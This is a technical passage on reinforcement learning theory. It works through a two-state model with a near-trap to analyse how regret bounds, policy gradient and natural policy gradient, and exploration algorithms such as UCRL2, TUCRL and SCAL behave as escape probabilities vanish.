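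Potential-based reward shaping can change the maximum expected hitting cost without changing which policy is best. A designer assigns a number to each state and adds the change in this number to every reward, so the additions cancel whenever the agent returns to where it started. In the two-state model, the designer could add 1 to the reward for leaving b and subtract 1 from the reward for falling into it. This is the largest such change that keeps all rewards between 0 and 1. At q = 0.001, the cost of escaping from b then drops only from 1,000 to 999, because the agent still earns nothing until it escapes.

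### Constants that stay small in the wrong place

Wei and colleagues also analyse a second algorithm, MDP-OOMD, which runs a separate procedure for choosing actions in each state. Its regret is of order

$$\sqrt{t_{mix}^3\,\rho\,A\,T},$$

where ρ is here a mismatch coefficient, which compares how often the best policy and other policies visit each state. It is never larger than the hitting time that Wei and colleagues define for the whole process. The bound requires an ergodic process, so it does not cover the two-state model.

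The bound does cover the variant with the unavoidable trap, where "stay" also leads to b with probability 0.01, as long as q is positive. This variant's uniform mixing time is 117 steps at q = 0.001 and never exceeds 138 as q shrinks, and its mismatch coefficient stays at about 10, so the bound barely changes as q approaches 0.

As q falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, the best gain shrinks from 1/11 to about 1/10,000. A learner cannot lose more than the best gain times T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below that amount only after about 4 billion steps at q = 0.001 and 5 × 10¹⁵ steps at q = 0.000001. A bound can therefore become vacuous even if its constants stay finite, and comparing it with T alone would hide this.

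Peng's 2026 hitting-time bound for Q-learning has a counterpart for temporal-difference learning, which estimates the values of one fixed policy, the target, possibly from data that another policy generated. Peng shows that up to logarithms it needs

$$\frac{\varrho}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\mu_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}+\mathfrak{h}_\star$$

steps, where ϱ is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the target policy and the data-generating policy give to the same action.

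Suppose the data come from an agent that picks "stay" and "risky" equally often, and the target is the safe policy. Then p is 0.05 and ϱ is 2. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the terms are:

| Escape probability q | Share of time in g | Statistical term | Hitting-time term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 51 | 102,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 50,001 | 100 million | 1 million |

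An earlier bound had a mixing-time term in place of the hitting-time term, and at q = 0.001 it would be about 13,800. The new bound is about a tenth smaller, but both of its terms still grow in proportion to 1/q. The statistical term grows because the agent is rarely in g and so collects little data about the values there. Peng proves lower bounds that match both terms up to logarithms for certain classes of processes, using an example with three states and two actions. In those classes, rare visits limit any method that learns from the same kind of data.

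Some of these algorithms don't need to know the constants in advance. Peng's version of Q-learning uses the first half of the data only to count visits, then sets the step size for the second half from the smallest count of any state-action pair. However, the number of steps its guarantee requires still depends on μ_min and the hitting time. If the agent starts in b and does not leave it during the first half, the smallest count is zero. The rule then replaces it with 1 and the run continues, although the guarantee may require far more data. Similarly, Boone and Zhang's algorithm runs without knowing H, but its guarantee holds only if T is at least H⁵.

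Some older guarantees become much weaker when the learner has to guess the constant. E³, by Kearns and Singh, and R-max, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, take as input the number of steps after which the best policy's average reward is within ε of its gain. In the two-state model, starting from b, this is about 1/(qε), or 10,000 steps at q = 0.001 and ε = 0.1. A learner that doesn't know the number can try 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches the right value. But as Jaksch and colleagues point out, it has no rule for when to stop increasing the guess, and the guarantee then becomes exponential in the true number.

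## Why does policy gradient slow down once the agent mostly sits in the bad state?

The algorithms in the previous section estimate transition probabilities or action values and derive a policy from them. Policy gradient methods instead start with a policy and repeatedly change its action probabilities in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. That direction is an average over the states the current policy visits, so an agent that spends nearly all its time in b gets almost no information about the choice in g, the only choice that matters. When q falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, the simplest policy gradient method needs about 33,000 updates instead of 37 to abandon the risky policy, and each update takes about a thousand times as much experience.

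### The slope of the gain

Suppose the agent takes the risky action in g with probability u. Then p = 0.1u, and the gain is

$$\rho(u)=\frac{q}{0.1u+q},\qquad \frac{d\rho}{du} = -\,\frac{q}{0.1u+q}\cdot\frac{0.1}{0.1u+q}.$$

The fraction q/(0.1u + q) in the slope is the share of time the agent spends in g. The other fraction is the loss from taking the risky action once instead of staying, which is the 10% chance of landing in b times the bias difference between the two states, 1/(0.1u + q). At u = 1 and q = 0.001, the share is 0.0099 and the loss is 0.99, so the slope is −0.0098. At q = 0.000001, the loss is still almost 1, but the agent is in g for only one step in 100,001 on average, so the slope is about −0.00001.

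In every process where all policies share a single recurrent class, each state's contribution to the slope is the advantage of one action over another, multiplied by the state's stationary probability under the current policy. A mistake in a state the agent rarely visits therefore barely affects the slope, even if that mistake is why the visits are rare.

### Gradient domination and the mismatch coefficient

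A method that climbs a slope can get stuck on a peak that isn't the highest one, and the value of a policy is in general not a concave function of its action probabilities. Even so, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that every flat point is optimal if the learner's states cover those of an optimal policy. The property behind this result is gradient domination, which means that the size of the slope limits how far a policy can be from the best one. For the gain, it reads

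$$\rho^*-\rho^\pi\;\le\;\max_s\frac{\mu^{*}(s)}{\mu^{\pi}(s)}\;\cdot\;\max_{\pi'}\sum_{s,a}\big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,\frac{\partial\rho^\pi}{\partial\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where μ* and μ^π are the stationary distributions of an optimal policy and of the current one. The ratio is the average-reward form of the mismatch coefficient. The other factor is the best first-order improvement, which is the largest increase in gain that a straight-line extrapolation of the current slope would predict.

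The inequality follows from an identity that Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, state for processes with one recurrent class:

$$\rho^*-\rho^\pi=\sum_s\mu^{*}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Here Q^π(s,a) is the total reward relative to the gain when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Replacing π* with the best action in each state according to Q^π can only increase the sum, and it makes every state's contribution nonnegative. We can then bound each weight μ*(s) by μ^π(s) times the largest ratio μ*(s)/μ^π(s). The sum is therefore at most this ratio times the best first-order improvement, because the derivative of the gain with respect to π(a | s) is μ^π(s)Q^π(s,a).

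In the two-state model the optimal policy is always in g, so the coefficient is (0.1u + q)/q. The best first-order improvement comes from lowering u to zero, and it is u times the size of the slope. Their product is 0.1u/(0.1u + q), which is exactly the gap 1 − ρ(u), so the inequality is an equality for every u. For an agent that always takes the risky action:

| Escape probability q | Gap to the best gain | Best first-order improvement | Mismatch coefficient |
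|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.0098 | 101 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 100,001 |
| 0 (start in g) | 1 | 0 | infinite |

When q = 0, every policy with u > 0 has a gain of 0, and only u = 0 has a gain of 1. The gradient is therefore zero at every u > 0, so policy gradient never changes u if it starts there.

### From slopes to steps of learning

Suppose the learner knows the slope exactly and lowers u by the size of the slope at each update, stopping at zero. Starting from u = 1, it reaches u = 0 after 37 updates at q = 0.001 and after about 33,300 at q = 0.000001.

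The gain barely rises for most of that time. At q = 0.000001, 20,000 updates lower u to about 0.74 and raise the gain only from 0.000010 to 0.000014. The gain is still below 0.001 ten updates before the end. The slope steepens as u falls, because the agent spends more time in g, so almost all of the improvement comes in the last few updates. A plot of the reward would look flat for 33,000 updates, as it would if q were zero.

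A real learner has to estimate the slope from experience, which requires visits to g. A round trip from g to b and back takes about 1/q steps on average. Even if one round trip per update were enough, learning would take about 38,000 steps at q = 0.001, or ten hours at one step per second. At q = 0.000001 it would take 33 billion steps, or about a thousand years. The time grows roughly with the square of 1/q, because the number of updates and the steps per update both grow in proportion to 1/q. A learner that switches to the other action after its first fall needs only one round trip.

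The usual way of representing a policy, softmax, makes this worse. The learner adjusts an unrestricted number for each action, and the action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. The slope with respect to these numbers has an additional factor of u(1 − u), which is nearly zero when the policy is nearly deterministic. At u = 0.99 and q = 0.000001, the slope is 0.0000001, about a hundred times smaller than before. Agarwal and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient still converges to the optimum if the agent can start in every state, but they give no rate and conjecture that convergence can be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states. They obtain a polynomial rate by adding a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero.

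### What restarts do

Agarwal and colleagues define the mismatch coefficient for discounted problems, in which episodes start from a chosen distribution ν. The discounted visits of a policy π that starts from a distribution σ are

$$d^{\pi}_{\sigma}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr{}^{\pi}(s_t=s\mid s_0\sim\sigma),$$

and the coefficient is the largest value over all states of d*_σ(s)/ν(s), where d*_σ is the distribution of visits under an optimal policy. The learner trains on starts from ν, while σ describes the starts on which we want the policy to do well. The two can differ, and choosing a broad ν helps even if the agent will later always start in the same place.

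If ν is uniform, the coefficient can't exceed the number of states, as Xiao (2022) notes in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*. The reason is that d*_σ(s) is at most 1 and ν(s) is one divided by the number of states. For the two-state model the cap is 2, whatever the value of q. Gradient domination in its discounted form uses the ratio d*_σ/d^π_ν, which is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the coefficient. That gives 200 for γ = 0.99, but the actual ratio is much smaller:

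| Escape probability q | Average-reward coefficient | Ratio of discounted visits, uniform restarts | Coefficient relative to ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 100,001 | 22 | 2 |
| 0 | infinite | 22 | 2 |

These figures are for the risky policy with γ = 0.99 and σ concentrated on g. Half the episodes start in g, and the agent stays there for 10 steps on average before it falls. The learner therefore keeps collecting data about g even if no agent ever leaves b. If we measure the discounted value as reward per step and keep the same step size as before, the learner reaches u = 0 after 11 updates at q = 0.000001.

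The proven guarantee is far more pessimistic. For gradient ascent that projects each update back onto valid probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues show that the best policy found is within ε of the optimum after

$$\frac{64\,\gamma\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\,\Big\|\frac{d^{*}_{\sigma}}{\nu}\Big\|_\infty^2$$

updates. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, which is a tenth of the largest possible value, this is about 10¹³ for the two-state model. Part of the excess comes from the tiny step size that the theorem prescribes. Xiao reduces the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε and removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ), but the square of the coefficient remains.

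Any method that relies on the gradient needs some condition on coverage. Agarwal and colleagues show this with a chain of H + 2 states and four actions, in which the only reward is at the far end and the discount factor is H/(H + 1). If the policy gives the action that leads toward the reward a probability below 1/4 in every state, then for H = 600 the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy's value is at least 75 below the best one. No transition in this chain is unlikely, but the agent keeps drifting away from the reward, as on the ladder described earlier. Methods such as E³ and R-max can still solve the chain with a polynomial number of samples, because they deliberately visit unfamiliar states.

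### Agents that never restart

Restarting in g requires someone to put the agent there. A deployed machine, or any agent with a single unbroken stream of experience, starts only once, so the starting distribution soon stops affecting which states it sees.

Many common implementations of policy gradient have this problem even when they use a discount factor. They store recent states in a buffer and draw from it uniformly, so in a task that never ends, states appear in proportion to their stationary probabilities. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, compare this shortcut with the correct discounted weighting, for policies with a separate number for each state and action. They assume that the process is ergodic and that the chain is aperiodic under every policy. Under these conditions the shortcut still converges to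 the optimal policy. With softmax policies and a unique best action in each state, its error eventually exceeds that of the correct method by the factor

$$\frac1S\sum_s\frac{d^{*}_{\nu}(s)}{\mu^{*}(s)},$$

which can also be below 1, in which case the shortcut is faster.

The two-state model violates the assumption because it is not ergodic. In the variant with the unavoidable trap, "stay" also leads to b with probability 0.01. This variant satisfies the assumption for every positive q, as long as one action in b is slightly worse at escaping than the other. With uniform starts and γ = 0.99, the factor is about 2 at q = 0.001 and about 1,260 at q = 0.000001.

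Wang and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two ways of weighting states vanishes as γ goes to 1. Near a trap, however, the factor is still about 26 at γ = 0.9999 and q = 0.000001, because a small absolute difference is a large relative one for a state as rare as g. In their experiments with neural networks, the shortcut often learned faster than the corrected method when the discount factor was small. Their never-ending task was a grid with a cliff, where falling off returns the agent to the start. Because this grid resets the agent after its worst mistake, the results are weak evidence about states that are hard to leave.

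### Natural policy gradient

Since the slope is small mainly because the agent is rarely in g, a method could divide out that rarity. Natural policy gradient does this. It multiplies the slope by the inverse of a matrix that measures how much each parameter changes the policy's behaviour, averaged over the states the agent visits. The state frequencies appear in both the matrix and the slope, so they cancel. For softmax policies with separate parameters for each state, the update becomes

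$$\pi_{new}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\Big),$$

where η is the step size and the advantage A^π(s,a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in s.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that with exact advantages this method comes within ε of the best value after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, the number of actions or the mismatch coefficient. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, it is 2,000 updates instead of 10¹³.

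The average-reward counterpart of this update works equally well in the two-state model. Each update lowers the log-odds of the risky action by η times 0.1/(0.1u + q), which is close to η when u is near 1, however small q is. Starting from u = 0.99 with η = 1, the learner reaches a gain of almost 1 after seven updates, whether q is 0.001 or 0.000001.

This assumes that the learner knows the advantages in g. If it has to estimate them from its own experience, it must visit g and try both actions there. At u = 0.99, the agent takes the risky action 99 times on average before it first stays, and it falls about ten times before then. At q = 0.000001, it therefore needs about ten million steps to try staying once, or four months at one step per second. Natural policy gradient keeps the number of updates from growing, but the time per update still grows as 1/q.

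The same difficulty appears when action values are estimated. For a version of natural policy gradient that fits action values to samples, the bound of Agarwal and colleagues has a term that grows with √(κ·ε_stat). Here ε_stat is the error of the fit due to limited data, and κ measures how well the starting distribution covers the directions that matter for the comparison policy. With a separate parameter for each state and action, and starting actions chosen uniformly, κ equals the mismatch coefficient. If the fitting error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, the number of samples the bound requires grows with the square of the coefficient. For a method with growing step sizes that estimates values with a simulator, Xiao's bound on the number of samples contains the cube of the coefficient. With uniform starts in the two-state model, the cube is 8. Without restarts,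 the coefficient is 100,001 and would contribute a factor of about 10¹⁵.

### Counting visits to transient states

The results so far assume either discounting or a single recurrent class. Two papers by Lee and Ryu extend policy gradient to undiscounted problems. They use the fact that all policies that give every action a positive probability, as softmax policies always do, have the same recurrent and transient states. These policies can still differ in how long they take to reach a recurrent class. Under any of them, the expected number of visits to transient states is finite and can take the place of the discounted visits.

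Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, study the undiscounted sum of rewards, as in training a language model that receives one reward at the end of an answer. They assume that this sum is finite for every policy, so the reward in recurrent states must be zero. The two-state model violates this assumption because an agent that always stays collects reward forever. The variant with the unavoidable trap satisfies it at q = 0, because every agent eventually enters b, never leaves, and earns nothing afterwards. For any positive q, however small, the agent keeps returning to g, so its total reward is infinite and the theorems do not apply.

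At q = 0 in this variant, the constants depend on how long the agent takes to fall. With natural policy gradient, step sizes that grow fast enough and nonnegative rewards, the gap to the best total reward shrinks at each update by at least the factor 1 − 1/ϑ, where ϑ is the largest ratio of expected visits under the best policy to the starting probability of a state. With uniform starts the best policy makes 100 visits to g per start there, so ϑ is 100 and the guaranteed reduction is 1% per update. If the learner has to estimate values with a simulator, the required number of samples is of order

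$$\frac{t_{1/2}^{3}\,\vartheta^2\,C^2\,R^2\,SA}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here R is the largest reward, C is the largest expected number of steps before the agent falls, and t_{1/2} is the number of steps after which the chance of still being in a transient state is at most 1/2. For the best policy C is 100 and t_{1/2} is 69. All of these constants are finite, but if the fall took ten times as long, the bound would be about ten million times larger.

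Undiscounted values can also jump under an arbitrarily small change in policy. Lee and Ryu give an example with a state where staying forever yields 0, but any positive probability of leaving yields −1. The best policy never leaves, so every policy that gives all actions a positive probability is worse by 1. When q = 0, the gain of the two-state model jumps in the same way at u = 0. If rewards are nonnegative, the total reward cannot jump this way at the best policy, but the gain still can.

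### Policy gradient with several recurrent classes

For the gain, Lee and Ryu derive a gradient that covers processes with any number of recurrent classes:

$$\nabla\rho^{\pi}=\sum_{s\ \text{recurrent}}\mu^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)\;+\sum_{s\ \text{transient}}\delta^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,K^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The starting distribution must give every state a positive probability. μ^π(s) is the long-run share of time spent in s from those starts, δ^π(s) is the expected number of visits to a transient state s, and K^π(s,a) is the expected gain after taking action a in s. The part for transient states measures how each action affects which recurrent class the agent ends up in.

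The gradient of the gain is useful when a choice leads to one of several traps. In Zurek and Chen's three-state example, suppose the tempting action leads to the worthless state with probability 1/1,000, and the agent takes the safe action, which secures 0.5 per step, with probability 0.01. Starting in the first state, the agent has a gain of 0.455, because it usually takes the safe action before the tempting one sends it to the worthless state. Raising the probability of the safe action increases the gain with a slope of about 4, so the learner has a clear signal to improve. The best gain is 0.5, and policies that give both actions a positive probability can come as close to it as we like.

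To prove a rate, Lee and Ryu require every action to keep a probability of at least α. With a constant step size η, the gap to the best such policy after k updates is at most

$$\frac{1}{k+1}\Big(\frac{D_0}{\eta}+C_\alpha\,\Delta_0\Big),$$

where D₀ measures the distance from the initial policy to the best one and Δ₀ is the initial gap in gain. The constant C_α is the largest ratio, over all states and all pairs of permitted policies, between how often one policy visits a state and how often the other does. It is a mismatch coefficient for the worst pair of policies. With suitably growing step sizes the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/C_α per update. According to Lee and Ryu, these are the first convergence results for policy gradient in average-reward processes with several recurrent classes.

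They don't say how the constants behave as the probability of leaving a state goes to zero, but we can calculate them for the two-state model. The expected target time in the table is the expected time to reach a state drawn at random from the stationary distribution. It appears in their bound for learning with a simulator and equals 1/(p + q) in the two-state model.

| Escape probability q | Minimum probability α | Best permitted gain | C_α | Largest expected target time |
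|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 99 | 999 |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.9 | 91 | 900 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000011 | 0.9 | 90,000 | 900,000 |

If α stays at 0.01, both constants stay small as q shrinks, and C_α never exceeds 99. But the learner must then take the risky action at least once in a hundred visits to g. At q = 0.000001, even the best permitted policy spends 99.9% of its time in b, so the guarantee only covers convergence to a bad policy. To allow a gain of 0.9, α must shrink along with q, and both constants then grow in proportion to 1/q.

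At q = 0.000001 and a permitted gain of 0.9, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only after about 800,000 updates. With one natural choice of distance between policies, the method is natural policy gradient with a lower limit on probabilities, and it reaches that gap in seven updates from u = 0.99. So when the learner knows the values exactly, the large constant comes from how the bound is proved.

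The simulator bound is much worse. With growing step sizes, it contains C_α to the sixth power, the target time cubed and the largest relative value to the fourth power. All three grow as 1/q, so making q a thousand times smaller multiplies the bound by about 10³⁹. Lee and Ryu suggest reducing the variance of the estimates to improve the bound, and leave open how α should depend on the desired accuracy.

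At q = 0 every permitted policy has a gain of 0, and C_α is 99 for α = 0.01. The theorem compares the learner only with permitted policies, so any initial policy is already optimal by that standard before the first update. An agent that starts in g and always stays has a gain of 1, but its policy is not permitted.

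## Can a learner tell a very slow escape from no escape at all?

Until the first escape, an agent in b has the same experience at q = 0.000001 as at q = 0. Waiting longer without an escape lowers the largest q that fits the data but never brings it to zero. A learner can therefore conclude that b is a trap only by assuming something it can't learn from its data, such as a minimum nonzero transition probability.

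### What waiting in b can show

The chance of spending m steps in b without escaping is (1 − q)^m. The usual 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$q_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m},$$

where the 3 comes from ln 20 ≈ 3.

| Steps in b without escape | 95% upper limit on q | Chance of this if q = 0.001 | Chance of this if q = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 90% | 99.9% |
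| 1,000 | 0.003 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | almost 0 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | almost 0 | 0.005% |

After 1,000 steps without an escape, the learner can reject any per-step escape probability q above 0.003 with 95% confidence. But an agent with q = 0.00001 stays trapped that long 99% of the time. Failing to escape is never evidence against q = 0, because an agent with q = 0 always fails. A single escape rules out q = 0, and if it comes within m steps, the learner can also conclude with 95% confidence that q is at least about 0.05/m.

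Researchers in statistical model checking, who simulate a system many times to estimate how likely it is to reach some state, face the same problem. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) point out in *What Are the Odds?* that a die that shows the same face a million times in a row could still be fair. They also criticise the field's standard tool, Hoeffding's inequality, whose upper limit shrinks only as one over the square root of m. After 1,000 steps without escape, it gives an upper limit of 0.039, compared with 0.003 from the formula above. Lowering the limit to 0.00001 takes 15 billion steps with Hoeffding's inequality and 300,000 with the formula.

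A Bayesian learner can compute the probability that b is a trap, but the result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the learner gives q = 0 a probability of 1/2 and otherwise treats all values of q as equally likely. After 1,000 steps without escape, it is 99.9% sure that b is a trap. If it still gives q = 0 a probability of 1/2 but considers only q = 0.00001 as an alternative, it is 50.2% sure. If it treats all values of q as equally likely, with no extra weight on zero, it never concludes that b is a trap. After m steps without escape, it assigns probability 1/2 to seeing no escape in the next m + 1 steps.

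### Settling or trying again

Telling the two cases apart matters when trying to escape means giving up reward. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, study a family of processes much like the earlier example where an agent in b could settle for a reward of 0.3. The agent starts in b, where it can settle for a reward of 1/2 or try to leave and receive 0. Each try succeeds with probability q and takes the agent to g, where it can stay and earn 1 per step.

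As in that example, trying is best for every positive q and settling is best at q = 0, here with a gain of 1/2. The diameter and the bias span are both 1/q for every positive q. At q = 0 the diameter is infinite, and Fruit and colleagues give the bias span as 1/2. (This is the value if an agent placed in g earns 1 once and then returns to b. If it could stay in g, the span would be 0 by the definition used so far. An agent that starts in b never finds out.)

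Fruit and colleagues prove a limit on how well any algorithm can do across the whole family. Suppose that, for some constants C₁ and α and every positive q, an algorithm keeps its expected regret below T/6 whenever the run length T exceeds C₁/q^α steps. Then at q = 0 its regret must eventually exceed every bound of the form C₂(ln T)^β. This holds even if the algorithm knows T and that the process belongs to the family.

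Until the agent reaches g, its experience is the same for every q, so a deterministic algorithm makes the same choices up to that point. A randomised algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones. The proof uses N, the number of times the agent tries in T steps if no try succeeds. At q = 0, each try adds 1/2 to the regret, for a total of N/2. At positive q, all N tries fail with probability (1 − q)^N, in which case the regret is at least T/2.

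Now take q = 1/N. For N of at least 10, the chance that all tries fail is above 1/3, so the expected regret is at least T/6. The algorithm can therefore keep its promise for this q only if T is smaller than C₁N^α, which means that N must be larger than (T/C₁)^(1/α). (If N stayed below 10 forever, the process with q = 1/10 would break the promise.) The regret at q = 0 is therefore at least

$$\frac12\Big(\frac{T}{C_1}\Big)^{1/\alpha},$$

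which eventually outgrows any power of ln T.

The result implies only a small loss at q = 0. With α = 2 and C₁ = 1, the algorithm must try at least 1,000 times in a million steps, which loses 500 of the 500,000 units of reward it could have earned, or 0.1%. This share shrinks as the run gets longer. Logarithmic regret at q = 0 leads to a far larger loss if an exit exists. An algorithm that tries only 10 ln T times needs more than 10⁴³ steps to make 1,000 tries, the average number needed to escape at q = 0.001. Fruit and colleagues conclude that an algorithm should give up logarithmic regret rather than wait exponentially long.

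### Optimism about unseen transitions

UCRL2 plans for the most favourable process that fits its data, so for a state that the agent has never visited it assumes the highest possible reward and the largest probability of getting there that the data allow. This probability shrinks with each failed try but never reaches zero. In the confidence intervals of Fruit and colleagues, it is

$$\frac{49}{3}\cdot\frac{\ln(2SAt/\delta)}{N-1}$$

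after N tries by step t, where δ is the permitted chance of error. With two states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and t = 1,000,000, this is about 308/N, roughly a hundred times the 3/N derived above. It is larger partly because it has to hold for all transitions and all times at once.

The plan's gain is 1 whatever the size of this probability, even if reaching a state with reward 1 takes a billion steps. The optimistic model therefore never contains a trap, and the learner always has a reason to try again.

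At q = 0 in the family above, neither action leads to g. UCRL2 starts without this information, so it treats both actions as possible exits and weighs the higher reward of settling against its larger number of failures. With the limit above, it tries about once for every two times it settles, so its regret is about T/6 and keeps growing in proportion to T.

Algorithms that draw a random model from a posterior distribution instead of choosing the best one can have the same property. The algorithm in Agrawal and Jia (2017), *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, starts with a positive count for every possible next state, whether or not the agent has seen that transition. For actions the agent has tried often, every model the algorithm draws therefore gives every transition a positive probability. This is correct at every positive q, at least for the transition from b to g. Their guarantee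 assumes a finite diameter, so it does not apply at q = 0.

Fruit and colleagues point out a related problem in other researchers' Bayesian guarantees, which contain a bound H on the bias span of every process the prior allows. They find that for most continuous priors this bound is very likely infinite. In the family above, for example, a uniform prior over q allows values arbitrarily close to zero, so the span 1/q has no upper limit.

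### Giving up on a transition for a while

Unreachable states are common even where nobody has built a trap, because designers often define the state space as all combinations of several variables. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car has to rock its way up a hill, the state is a position and a velocity. The car cannot be moving right at the left edge of the track, because it would have had to gather speed from beyond the edge, but the state space includes such combinations.

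Fruit and colleagues designed the algorithm TUCRL (truncated UCRL) for these cases. It works like UCRL2, except that it sometimes sets the probability of an unseen transition to zero. The rule applies to transitions from a state the agent has visited to one it has not. TUCRL rules out such a transition if the agent has tried the action N times and

$$N-1 > \sqrt{\frac{t}{SA}},$$

where t is the number of steps so far. If a transition exists but has not occurred after that many tries, its probability is probably so small that the agent should explore other actions first.

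The threshold grows with t, so the agent later reconsiders every exclusion. With two states and two actions, TUCRL allows about 500 tries in the first million steps, 5,000 in the first hundred million and 500,000 in the first trillion. If q = 0.001, the agent has a 39% chance of escaping within 500 tries and a 99% chance within 5,000. If q = 0, the agent loses 250 units of reward over 500 tries, or 0.05% of what it could have earned in a million steps. These counts are approximate, because TUCRL follows each plan for a while before it recalculates.

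Its regret is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$D^{C}\sqrt{\Gamma^{C}S^{C}AT} + (D^{C})^2S^3A$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. Here S^C is the number of states that the agent can reach from the start, Γ^C is the largest number of possible next states for any action there, and D^C is the diameter of that part of the process. Unreachable states therefore no longer make the bound infinite, although they still count in S.

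In the family of settling and trying, D^C is 1/q for every positive q. At q = 0 the reachable part contains only b, so there are no trips to measure and D^C becomes small again, as H and B + H did in the two-state model. The guarantee is weak for near-traps. With S = A = 2, D^C = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the term for the early phase alone, with the constant from the proof, falls below T only after about 10¹³ steps, compared with about 2.7 × 10¹¹ steps for the UCRL2 bound.

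Fruit and colleagues tested TUCRL on the taxi problem, in which a taxi picks up a passenger on a small grid and drives to a destination. The process has 500 states, one for each combination of taxi position, passenger position and destination, and 100 of them are unreachable from any starting state. UCRL2's regret grew linearly, whereas TUCRL learned. With the unreachable states removed, TUCRL performed only slightly worse than UCRL2. Fruit and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs and shrank the confidence intervals to a hundredth of their theoretical width. The experiment therefore shows how the algorithms differ, but not that TUCRL with full-width intervals learns the taxi problem in a reasonable time.

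In a smaller process with three states, one of them unreachable, TUCRL's regret stayed nearly flat for long periods and then jumped. It jumped whenever the growing threshold again allowed transitions to the unreachable state and the agent spent a whole episode searching for it. The jumps became less frequent, but total regret still grew as √T. The lower bound for the family of settling and trying explains why TUCRL can't avoid this growth without giving up its guarantee for slow exits.

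TUCRL does not protect an agent from falling into a trap. Fruit and colleagues assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. In the two-state model at q = 0, this assumption fails if the agent starts in g and has a risky action available. It holds if the agent starts in b, but then the best possible gain is 0. An agent using TUCRL can therefore learn when to stop looking for a better state, but not which unexplored states to avoid.

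### A known bound on the bias span

An algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret at q = 0 if it is given an upper bound on H. SCAL, an earlier algorithm by Fruit and other researchers, considers only plans whose bias span is at most this bound. In the family above, a plan to leave through an exit with probability q has a span of 1/q, so with a bound of 1,000, SCAL ignores every exit with a probability below 0.001. According to Fruit and colleagues, it should have logarithmic regret at q = 0, and it learns efficiently when q is at least 0.001, but it has no guarantee for values between 0 and 0.001. In their taxi experiment, SCAL did better than TUCRL because it was given the bound.

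Bartlett and Tewari originally described REGAL with a softer version of this limit. It subtracts a multiple C of the bias span from each model's gain and picks the model with the highest result, rather than excluding models with a large span. In the family above, an optimistic exit with probability q′ scores 1 − C/q′, and settling scores 1/2 − C/2. With C = 0.001 and q′ = 3/m after m failed tries, the learner stops after about 1,500 tries. But the theorem requires a value of C that depends on how often the agent will visit each state in the coming episode, so nobody can run this version as stated.

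Their version for learners without a bound on H repeatedly doubles a guess, but Fruit and colleagues found a major flaw in the proof of its regret bound. Boone and Zhang's algorithm also needs no bound on H. It limits the span of its plans to T^(1/5), so in a run of 10¹⁵ steps it effectively ignores exits with a probability below 0.001. Unlike SCAL's fixed limit, this one loosens as the run gets longer.

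### Assuming a smallest transition probability

Researchers in model checking usually make the assumption directly. They suppose that every transition that exists has a probability of at least some known number, p_min. If an action could lead out of b, the chance of missing the exit in n tries would then be at most (1 − p_min)^n. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, use this to calculate how many tries make the chance of a mistake at most δ:

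$$n \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}.$$

With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 299 tries. The calculation is the same as for the waiting-time limit of 3/m. After 299 failures the upper limit on q drops below 0.01, and the assumption rules out every value between 0 and 0.01, so only q = 0 remains.

Checking many actions at once requires relatively few extra tries of each action. Ashok and colleagues divide the permitted error among all transitions. For 3,000 state-action pairs with p_min = 0.01 and a total error of 5%, each pair needs 1,553 tries, about five times as many as a pair checked alone.

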